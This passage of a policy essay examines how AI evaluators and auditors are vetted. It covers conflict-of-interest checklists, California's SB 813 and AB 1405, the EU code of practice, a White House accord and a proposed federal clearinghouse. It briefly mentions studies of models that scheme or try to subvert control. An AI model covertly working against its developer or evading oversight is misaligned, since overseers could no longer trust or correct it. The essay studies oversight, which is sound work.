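Under the main independence terms, which Bak-Coleman quotes, the developer must not have "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. The checklist covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or one of its direct competitors.

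An evaluator can answer that last question truthfully without disclosing a relevant past or prospective job. One member of METR's team assessing Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR correctly answered "No" because the person did not yet work there. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist does not mention his earlier job. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

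Bak-Coleman finds other gaps in AEF-1. It does not stop an evaluator's donors from holding undisclosed stakes in AI companies, has no remedy for an evaluator's fear of losing future access, and bars control by the developer under evaluation but not by that developer's competitor. American heart specialists have a stricter rule on competitors for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A member with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion may take part but not vote on the recommendation.

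On 18 September 2026 the Forum published a letter on embedded evaluators. More than 200 people have signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent of the company, control what they write, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest.
2. Companies should embed several evaluators with different expertise and viewpoints, and encourage them to share where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
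3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and free to speak to the company's board. The company may redact reports only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as privacy or security.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators should be confident of keeping their funding after publishing them.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior staff who assess risks, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

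Nobody appears to check whether evaluators or companies comply with either document. Evaluators fill in the AEF-1 checklist themselves, and outsiders can check the answers only against public facts, as Bak-Coleman did. There is no public sign that the Forum has ever audited a member's answers or expelled anyone. The letter's signatories want such conditions "standardized, codified, and enforced" but do not propose who should enforce them. They signed as individuals, so the letter binds no organisation.

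Transluce's chief executive and two of its senior staff signed the letter. Two months later, Transluce agreed to work inside OpenAI for six weeks, in a programme that appeared much more restrictive than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Accepting limited access may have been sensible, since Transluce might otherwise have had none. But if the terms did fall short of the letter, the Forum, which Transluce chairs, was the obvious body to object.

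### Guidance from labs and governments

The developers have an association too, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), whose August 2025 guidance divides outside assessments into three kinds. An evaluator can confirm a developer's own work by repeating its tests, reviewing their design, or checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion. It can also test the model with its own methods. Or it can supply extra staff and expertise for the developer's internal testing, in which case it may not be judging the developer's safety claims. When a developer thanks an evaluator in a safety report, the evaluator could have done any of these, so readers need to know which.

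The guidance mainly describes what member companies do or are considering. The Frontier Model Forum did not present these practices as standards, because no standards existed. It also put off matching its terms to those used by accreditors in other industries. The document therefore gives evaluators and developers a common vocabulary, but it does not endorse any evaluator or set a test for evaluators to pass.

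OpenAI co-founded the association, according to the company's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, and issued its own evaluation playbook in May 2026. AI Glimpse reported that OpenAI's guidelines cover what to evaluate and how, but leave decisions about transparency to individual evaluators and companies.

Governments cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. In December 2025, Britain's technology department announced that the UK would coordinate the network (DSIT, 2025).

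The network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators around the time of a meeting in Seoul in 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Under the guidance, evaluators should define what they want to measure, choose suitable tests, get the model's best possible performance, and record every change they make. A competent reviewer could use this advice to find faults in another evaluator's work.

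The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. METR and Apollo Research do much of their work in these areas. UK AISI acknowledged that the network's members have not settled how closely evaluators' reports should follow a common template.

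In a companion post, *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED), Canada's AI safety institute recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer. But the network's guidance is advisory, and its members have not used it to approve particular evaluators. The members also have national interests. NIST (2026), which houses the American institute, said the institute would use the network to advocate for US interests.

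### Judging a piece of work

METR has vouched for particular pieces of work, within limits. In October 2025, it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. The same month, it described its recommendations on OpenAI's experiments with the gpt-oss models and how OpenAI had responded. Readers can check either review against what the company published.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims, such as a claim that a model is not secretly working against the developer.

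By contrast, when OpenAI calls METR an independent assessor, it endorses the organisation. Such an endorsement is more useful to a buyer choosing an evaluator for next year, but harder to refute, because it may cover future staff and kinds of tests METR has never tried. Endorsements of particular work, such as those Mozilla's code auditors publish, avoid this problem and could over time form a record for judging an evaluator as a whole.

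### Who depends on whom

The ties among these organisations affect how much their endorsements are worth. The table combines the evaluators' own disclosures, ties that Bak-Coleman traced, and a list of AI Safety Fund research grants reproduced on the reference site Longterm Wiki. Frontier developers and charities set up the fund together.

| Evaluator | Known ties |
|---|---|
| METR | Donations from the UK AI Security Institute, a contract with the EU's AI Office, free use of developers' models, and embedded access at Anthropic and OpenAI |
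| Apollo Research | An AI Safety Fund grant, earlier joint research with OpenAI, and embedded access there |
| SecureBio | An AI Safety Fund grant, and work for Anthropic as an evaluator |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | An AI Safety Fund grant, and a parent company with a large business built around Anthropic's models |
| Goodfire | An investment from Anthropic in 2025, and embedded access at OpenAI |
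| Transluce | Embedded access at OpenAI, and a head of governance who was once acting director of the American government institute |
| Guidelight | A chief executive who used to advise OpenAI and later worked for Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR |

METR is stricter about money than AEF-1 requires. It takes no money from AI companies and also refuses donations from people who work at frontier labs. But it relies on developers for a significant amount of free model use. It has also helped AI companies develop the safety policies they now follow, so when it judges how well a policy works, it could be judging its own advice.

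The UK AI Security Institute would be well placed to endorse METR because its own testers can recognise good work, but it also funds METR, so its endorsement would partly defend its own spending. The EU's AI Office pays METR for technical help and is also working out which outside evaluators are qualified. METR also runs a programme with RAND, another evaluator, to test models before release, which RAND's *Canary* describes.

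Goodfire's case is harder to classify. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, it may gain from a critical report on OpenAI, its competitor, but it could also gain from a favorable one if Goodfire needs more work from OpenAI to grow. Bak-Coleman points out that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Joint research raises a milder concern. Apollo Research has helped OpenAI stress-test its training against scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, and will now assess alignment at the same company. The earlier work gave Apollo valuable experience, but also a reason to hope that the methods it helped refine work.

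### Counting endorsements in a small network

A hypothetical network of four labs (North, South, East and West), six evaluators (Ash, Beech, Cedar, Elm, Fir and Oak) and two government institutes shows how much such ties can matter. A regulator applies the rule of three that many PGP users rely on, accepting any evaluator that three other members endorse, and all six qualify.

The regulator then looks into the members' finances. One foundation provides most of the money for Ash, Beech and Cedar. North has invested in Elm, and East owns a large part of West. The regulator treats each of these groups as a single member, because organizations in a group may share the same mistakes or interests. It no longer counts endorsements within a group, since they amount to self-endorsement.

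| Evaluator | Endorsed by | Simple count | Count after grouping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Beech, North, South, Institute One | 4 | 3 | Stays |
| Beech | Ash, Cedar, North | 3 | 1 | Drops out |
| Cedar | Ash, Beech, Fir, Institute One | 4 | 2 | Drops out |
| Elm | North, East, West | 3 | 1 | Drops out |
| Fir | Ash, Beech, Cedar | 3 | 1 | Drops out |
| Oak | Ash, East, West, Institute Two | 4 | 3 | Stays |

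Only Ash and Oak are left. Elm's removal looks right, because its support came from its own investor and two labs that count as one. Fir's removal looks unfair. Fir has no ties to anyone and drops out only because the three evaluators that praised it share a funder. All three may have read its work carefully and reached their opinions separately. Counting them as one assumes that they all make the same errors, which is probably too harsh.

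The result also depends on which ties the regulator counts. Suppose Beech finds other donors, the foundation now supplies only a tenth of its income, and the regulator ignores shares that small. Beech's endorsement of Cedar then counts, so Cedar has three and returns to the list, though nobody has changed their mind about Cedar's work. Suppose instead that Beech's funding stays as it was, but Institute One gives Ash a large grant, much as the British institute supports METR. Ash then loses Institute One's endorsement and drops off the list, which leaves only Oak.

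Somebody therefore has to collect the financial records, choose the threshold and hear appeals from evaluators like Fir. The members cannot easily do this themselves, because any threshold helps some of them and hurts others. The endorsements still come from peers, but whoever decides how to count them has much of the power of an accreditor.

### A newcomer and a critic

Yew, a new evaluator, has excellent staff but no contacts in the field. It has no endorsements, so it fails under either way of counting. Yew can ask an established evaluator to review its work, but that evaluator would be spending time on a future competitor. Yew also can't easily show its skill by studying an unreleased model, since labs give that access to evaluators they already know. An accrediting body could be required to consider every applicant, and could test Yew on the same model with a planted flaw that it gives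 every other applicant.

Holly, another outsider, is well known but has published harsh findings about all four labs. After grouping, the network has eight independent voices, and the labs account for three of them: North with Elm, East with West, and South. If none of those three will endorse Holly, it needs three endorsements from the other five.

Suppose each member willing to consider an outsider has a 50 per cent chance of endorsing a good one, independently of the others. An outsider on friendly terms with the labs needs three endorsements from eight such members, and has about an 86 per cent chance of getting them. Holly needs three from only five, so its chance is 50 per cent. If those five also worry about annoying the labs, and each has only a 30 per cent chance of endorsing Holly, its chance falls to about 16 per cent. The probabilities are invented, but they show how labs could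 keep a critic out without openly opposing it.

Other evaluators might also hold back because Holly competes with them for a few places inside the labs. Impartial voting rules can remove this motive, but not the fear of offending a lab. The regulator could ignore endorsements from labs altogether, which would put Holly and its friendlier rivals on more equal terms but waste the labs' expertise. As a compromise, it could copy the heart specialists and let labs comment on an evaluator without counting their endorsements towards the three.

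### What peers can do quickly

Peers can find bad methods faster than anyone else. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance describes the faults a second team often finds when it repeats a test: errors in the code, scoring that favours certain answers, and results that change when someone slightly rewords a question. An experienced evaluator may spot such faults within days, long before an accreditor's next visit.

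Peers can also disagree in public. If one evaluator finds a model safe and another does not, a hospital or insurer knows to be careful, even without deciding who is right. OpenAI's embedded assessors may produce an early example of such disagreement. Transluce will study how well the company's internal evaluations capture deception and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, and one of their questions is whether evaluations can get a model to reveal attempts to subvert control, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The two teams will study closely related problems, and both plan to publish.

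Readers need enough detail to tell a real disagreement between evaluators from chance. In an example from ISED, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and its score on similar questions could plausibly be from 74 to 89 per cent. A second evaluator who reported 87 per cent on a different set of similar questions would not be contradicting the first. Readers also need to know what each evaluator could see. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which would help readers judge whether a difference in results came from the model or from the evaluators' access.

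Openness has already allowed one kind of check on evaluators, public criticism. Bak-Coleman could criticise METR over the job talks because METR had disclosed them in its report on Anthropic, even though the AEF-1 checklist did not require it to. He published his criticism within a month of the report and needed no permission from the Forum or any lab.

Disagreement is a useful check only if evaluators with different views can examine the same model. Labs still choose which evaluators get access, and they can avoid one like Holly without giving a reason. If the evaluators they admit agree, outsiders cannot tell whether the model is safe or the labs picked evaluators who tend to think alike.

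## What governments now require of AI auditors

Labs choose which evaluators may examine their models, but some governments have started to decide who may sell an AI audit. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets a state agency designate auditors it considers expert, and AB 1405 makes auditors join a public register. Both leave much of the detail to the agency, which has until 2028 to set the criteria for designation and until 2029 to open the register.

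### SB 813: an optional designation

California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. The law, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), defines these as AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. Companies, nonprofits, universities and individuals can apply, and must submit evidence of their qualifications and describe the tests they propose to use.

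In writing its criteria, the agency must consider at least whether an applicant:

1. can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable metrics and methods;
2. has staff with enough technical expertise;
3. identifies and manages conflicts of interest, including financial ones;
4. is independent of the company it assesses, with no operational or management dependence on it.

The legislature did not define "enough" expertise or set a minimum amount of experience, so the agency will have to do so.

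A designated organisation may take money from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, but may not accept terms that make the payment or its size depend on the result. An auditor will still want the company to hire it again. Suppose it charges a flat $500,000, and a mild report gives it a 90 per cent chance of next year's contract while a harsh one gives it 50 per cent. The harsh report then costs it $200,000 in expected fees, even though neither contract breaks the rule. This worry is realistic, because American audit firms were far more likely to change peer reviewers after a bad review.

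The rule is less clear about payments in kind. METR's investigation of the security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article republished by the office of state senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813. The rule appears to allow such credits if they don't depend on the findings, though the agency could still treat them as a conflict of interest.

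The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must take account of failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and any conduct that reasonably calls the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence into question. The last ground is broad enough to cover an auditor whose reports are repeatedly wrong. But the law does not require the agency to re-examine finished audits, so the agency may have to learn of repeated errors from complaints or the press. Designated organisations must report each year on their methods and on relevant changes in their governance and funding, but not on their audit findings.

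Peers advise on the criteria, but the agency decides which auditors qualify. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know which tests are weak, and each has a reason to object if a rival tries to build the criteria around its own methods. They might still agree on criteria that are easy on all their companies.

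Developers can build or run an AI system in California without hiring a designated organisation or having any audit at all. The main incentive to do either is that, in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, evidence that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is relevant, though it does not settle the case.

The bill originated with the nonprofit Fathom, according to the California Senate Rules Committee (2026). Earlier versions offered developers much more. In one, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but a lenient certifier could have shielded a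 careless developer from lawsuits. Legislators later replaced this plan with a state commission on AI standards and safety, then dropped the commission about two weeks before the bill became law.

### AB 1405: a compulsory register

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Another California law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an audit of whether a lab had followed its framework would probably be covered. A study of whether a model deceives its users might not be, in which case METR or Apollo Research could do one without registering. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 also covered assessments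 against "advanced" safety standards, but the final laws leave those out.

The law mostly requires auditors to disclose information when they register, and it sets no test of competence. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must supply its name and contact details, the California laws it audits under, any accreditations it holds, a written procedure that refers to the standards it applies, and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. It also issues a registration number, which the auditor must display in its advertising.

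Registered auditors must then follow rules on independence:

- They may not audit a company if they have a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such a tie.
- They may not audit their own work, including controls that they materially designed or ran for the company.
- Individuals may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit.
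- People who worked for the company in the previous 12 months, with material responsibility for the subject of the audit, may not take part.

These rules are in some respects stricter than AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard. For example, in a covered audit they would forbid job talks like those between Anthropic and a member of METR's team. But the ban on taking a job ends with the audit, whereas an earlier version of the bill would have extended it for another 12 months. Under the final law, an auditor who received a generous offer halfway through could leave it unanswered, finish the audit and accept the next day, unless the agency decided that the offer itself had impaired the auditor's independence.

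The auditor is also the first to judge whether its own ties are acceptable. Accenture's large joint business with Anthropic might well disqualify it from a covered audit of Anthropic, but the agency would investigate only after someone reported a violation. Any member of the public can report one, and auditors may not punish employees who do. If the agency confirms a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

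Outsiders may rarely have enough information to complain. The auditor must give its report to the company, including a description of anything it could not examine, but nobody has to publish it. The people most likely to notice a bad audit are therefore the auditor's own staff and the company that paid for it, and the company may have no reason to complain if it liked the result.

### The exemption for accountants

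Licensed accountants and accounting firms must also register, but AB 1405 treats them as meeting its rules on independence and report contents if they follow their own profession's standards. These include California's accountancy law and the AICPA's code of conduct and standards for attestation, in which an accountant reports on another party's claims. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the new law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

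The exemption spares accountants from having to follow two overlapping sets of rules, and they can already lose their licences. But it also exempts them from a rule that an audit team must collectively have any specialised expertise the work needs. The AICPA's code requires professional competence too, but the Board of Accountancy may struggle to judge whether a firm understood a test of an AI model.

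Peer review in accounting may not catch the problem either, since it passed many firms whose pension plan audits were deficient. It could likewise pass a firm whose audit of its only AI client was deficient.

### What each law checks

An accreditor has to establish an evaluator's identity, competence, independence and conduct. The two laws cover these differently:

| Question | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
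|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agency can demand documents to verify an application | The auditor gives its name and contact details for a public register |
| Competence | The agency judges it before designation | The auditor must field a competent team, but nobody checks before registration |
| Independence | The agency judges it before designation | Detailed rules apply, and the agency can investigate after a complaint |
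| Conduct | Annual reports, and the threat of suspension | Complaints, investigations, and the threat of removal |

Neither law creates a single accreditor. Under SB 813 the agency judges an auditor's competence, but its approval is optional for both auditors and developers. Under AB 1405 auditors must register to do covered work, but registration is weak evidence of skill. A developer could meet both laws by hiring a registered auditor that had never applied for designation under SB 813. Registered auditors can also list accreditations from other bodies, which leaves room for private accreditors.

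The agency may adopt further professional standards for registered auditors, including standards of competence. It could bring the laws closer together by taking these standards from its criteria for designation. It would still need specialists who can tell a good AI audit from a poor one, and they are scarce.

### Objections to SB 813

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, opposed SB 813 in a letter to McNerney on 25 August. It called the law premature because California had not decided which uses of AI need an outside audit or what the audit should examine. Designating auditors now could favour particular methods before anyone knows which are best.

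The Alliance also objected that the bill set few minimum qualifications. An applicant would not need a record of similar work, accreditation from a recognised body, or independently validated methods, yet customers and courts might treat a state designation as a mark of quality. It wanted California to rely instead on national and international accreditation and on companies' own risk management programmes and impact assessments.

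Its last objection was that the bill made an audit's compliance with an "identified" standard relevant in lawsuits, without settling who identifies standards or how. Companies might then feel obliged to buy audits to protect themselves in court, which would make a voluntary scheme compulsory in practice.

McNerney's office described the law as a voluntary, flexible framework that would require designated organisations to have suitable expertise, credible methods and independence. In an earlier press release, the office noted that independent evaluation had been one of the main recommendations of Newsom's expert panel on AI. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit", with more rules to follow.

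If she is right, California has reason to choose its auditors early. The European Union had to postpone its high-risk AI rules partly because its assessors were not ready. I think the Alliance has a stronger case on qualifications, because "sufficient technical expertise" could mean almost anything until the agency defines it. But its remedy would be hard to apply to frontier models. Few tests of those models have been validated the way it wants, so a strict rule might leave only auditors who check paperwork.

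The final law partly meets the objection about lawsuits, because nobody is liable solely for failing to comply with a standard under it. But it does not address how a court should interpret a developer's choice not to have an audit.

### The European code of practice

The European Union asks developers more directly to use outside evaluators. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to doing their own testing.

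A qualified evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk concerned, as well as skill and experience in testing models. It also needs suitable information security and must agree to protect any commercial secrets it sees. These requirements focus more on expertise and confidentiality than on money or jobs, which take up much of AB 1405.

Signatories do not need an outside evaluator if a model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. They can also go without one if they searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. In that case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

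The AI Act's notified bodies have no role in this, so the developer initially decides which evaluators are qualified. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could set requirements that no applicant could meet. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, could object more easily if it had its own assessment of the rejected evaluators. The scoring system it presented to experts in July 2026 could eventually provide one.

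### The White House accord

The American federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business, xAI, signed a two-page accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks on frontier models:

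1. The company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and how they behave.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees everyone else and receives their reports.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

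On 3 December the companies and the White House agreed that each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has settled the standards for the controls being audited. Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

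The auditor's task is also uncertain. Under the accord, the auditor is to assess the company's controls. Under the White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". An accounting firm might be well qualified to check that controls operate as described, but monitoring a model's safety requires people who can test models.

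Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticised the accord for not defining who qualifies to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which has certified Anthropic's AI management system and sells accredited AI audits, so it would probably gain if companies had to use accredited auditors. She asks for minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of assessors' work, with accreditation "where appropriate". She concedes that auditing experience alone does not qualify someone to assess every part of an AI system.

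The gap is real despite her interest in the matter. Anthropic could name Accenture as its auditor and OpenAI could name METR, and both companies would have kept their promises, even though the two auditors have very different ties to the companies they would examine. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If they use those meetings to define a qualified auditor, the companies being audited will have written the definition.

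### If states judge the same auditor differently

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits, which would create the steady demand for auditors that California's laws do not. Virginia HB 797 provides for a study of licensing. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) involves auditors, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft, has a section on independent verification. Any federal bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

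Without a federal rule, states could reach opposite decisions about the same auditor. Suppose an evaluator takes no money from labs but uses their models free of charge. California might designate it because the free access does not depend on its findings, while another state might refuse because it considers the free access too large a gift. Each decision could be correct under that state's rules.

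The effect on developers would depend on whether states recognize one another's approvals. Suppose three states each approve eight of 12 auditors, independently of one another. A developer that wants one audit to satisfy all three states can expect to choose from only three or four auditors (12 × ⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔ ≈ 3.6). If each state instead accepts any auditor that another has approved, between 11 and 12 will qualify everywhere on average, including some that two of the states rejected. Real states would often agree on which auditors to approve, which would bring both figures closer to eight. But separate approval tends to shrink an already small field, and automatic recognition gives weak auditors a reason to apply wherever the rules are easiest.

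SB 813 requires the agency, as far as practicable, to align its criteria with existing audit standards and accept audits done for substantially similar requirements, provided they also satisfy California's. This gives some protection against duplication, but the Business Software Alliance thought it too weak to stop California from becoming an outlier, because the agency does not have to follow international standards.

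Differences between states' rules would affect accountants less. AB 1405's exemption covers out-of-state accountants whom California already allows to practise there, so a Chicago firm could use it without a new Californian licence. Specialists in testing AI models have no comparable arrangement and might have to meet each state's requirements separately. The cost could determine which states an evaluator with 20 staff works in, but would matter little to a large accounting firm.

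Disagreement between states could be useful if one state caught something that another had missed and the second state learned of it. But SB 813 requires the agency to publish only its criteria, not its reasons for accepting or rejecting a particular auditor. An auditor that California suspended for misrepresenting its findings might keep its approval elsewhere, much as Microsoft trusted the certificate authority Fina when other browser makers did not. States could reduce this risk by sharing their decisions and the evidence for them, perhaps through a federal clearinghouse, even if they never agreed on a common test.

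## Proposals for a single accrediting body for AI evaluators

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, is the fullest American proposal so far for a single accrediting body. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from developers and choose which auditor examines which company.

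### A clearinghouse that chooses the auditor

Garcia and Siegel Singh point out that nobody relies on a carmaker's own word about crash safety or lets a drug company certify its own drug. Claims about the safety of AI, they write, still depend on tests by the developer or by a firm the developer picked. Their clearinghouse would:

1. oversee AI auditing firms directly, on the government's behalf;
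2. accredit auditors that meet clear minimum standards;
3. collect fees from developers that opt in, and use the money to support accredited auditors, including new ones;
4. assign an auditor to each audit.

The clearinghouse would go further than the PCAOB by assigning auditors. The PCAOB inspects audit firms but lets companies choose and pay them. California's laws also leave the choice to the developer. Under the clearinghouse, an auditor would not lose next year's contract for writing a harsh report, because the developer would have no say in who got it. The auditor might still hope for a job or a consulting contract from the developer, so the clearinghouse would need rules on those too.

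The government could instead test models itself, through an independent agency. In their Federation of American Scientists memo, Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that two Supreme Court decisions have made this less promising. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress had designed to be independent. Garcia and Siegel Singh expect such decisions to erode agencies' expertise and independence and to increase partisan influence over them. They want Congress to limit the government to overseeing private auditors, who would do the technical work.

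The same decisions would affect a federal clearinghouse. A president who can replace the head of an agency could probably replace the head of the clearinghouse, and the new head could then accredit friendlier firms. But private auditors would still write their own findings, which gives some protection. *Loper Bright* also makes vague wording risky. If Congress said only that auditors must be "qualified", a judge might decide what that means, so Congress would have to spell out the criteria or clearly authorise the clearinghouse to set them.

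The opt-in fee is a bigger weakness, because a developer that can leave after a harsh report regains much of the power that assignment took away, unless customers, insurers or the law give it a reason to stay. The pool of eligible auditors may also be very small. Suppose the clearinghouse has accredited 12 evaluators, of which four can test for biological risks. If one of the four has a contract with the developer and another is busy, only two remain, and the developer can easily guess which one will be assigned.

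### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues would give their proposed nonprofit overseer many of the PCAOB's powers, including inspections and fines. The overseer could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. This would test an evaluator's judgement much better than a review of its paperwork, but the developer would have to open its systems twice.

Accreditation would have tiers. People would first show basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then earn endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity or alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended). An organisation could qualify through its accredited staff and quality controls. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit.

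The paper is less definite about who should choose and pay the auditor. It says that letting companies choose has repeatedly caused problems in other industries and calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. In December 2026, the companies that had signed the White House accord were still preparing to hire their own auditors.

Brundage and colleagues also doubt that an overseer could easily keep standards high. If the standards are too rigid, auditors will follow a checklist and miss real risks. If they are too loose, developers will look for auditors likely to give a favourable opinion, and auditors will cut corners. Developers may also learn to satisfy a particular measure without making their models safer, an example of Goodhart's law. They recommend paying independent watchdogs to track the quality of audits, for example by checking whether two auditors reach similar conclusions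 from the same evidence.

Governments will also encourage corner-cutting if they demand more audits than the existing auditors can do well. Auditors have far less money than developers and may refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues suggest carefully limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, which the overseer could help define. They expect that the necessary laws could take time to pass. Until then, they would rely on pressure from customers, investors and insurers, though they concede that such pressure has limits.

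### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on assigning and paying auditors comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm or an engineering college since 1996. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that randomly assigned half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to a different audit system.

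| | Ordinary audits | Audits under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Random assignment |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central pool paid a flat fee that covered the work and a modest profit |
| Checks on readings | Very few | A 20 per cent chance that another agency would repeat the readings unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Pay depended on accuracy in the second year |

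The ordinary system already had a form of accreditation. Audit teams needed members with suitable degrees and had to be recertified every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off a firm for inaccurate reports.

None of this had made the audits reliable. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, well below the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many false readings were just below the limit, where they could pass without looking suspiciously good.

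The researchers measured honesty by comparing auditors' readings with repeat measurements at the same places. Under the ordinary system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a plant meeting the standard. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

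The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pollution levels vary), and the dirtiest plants cut theirs most. Those plants had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

This is strong evidence against relying on accreditation alone when companies choose and pay their auditors. It does not show which part of the new system mattered most, because every plant in it got all the changes. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that accuracy pay helped in the second year, but that part of the study was not randomised. They also caution that the results may not apply in other industries or countries. The regulator was unusually committed, and it approved the changes and was part of the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation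 in India*.

Pollution audits are easier to check than AI evaluations. A second agency can measure the same chimney two weeks later and show that an auditor's number was wrong, but two competent evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Linking pay to agreement could therefore punish the one who noticed something new. Audits in Gujarat were also compulsory. The regulator could close a plant that failed to submit one, or cut off its water and electricity, whereas a developer could decline to join the clearinghouse.

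Random checks would also deter a small group of evaluators less if each does only a few audits. If each false report has a 20 per cent chance of being checked, an auditor who files ten has an 89 per cent chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An AI evaluator that does only three audits a year, and softens all of them, has a 49 per cent chance. To raise that to 89 per cent, the clearinghouse would have to repeat just over half of all audits. It might be cheaper to repeat only the most important tests in each audit.

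### Objections to a single body

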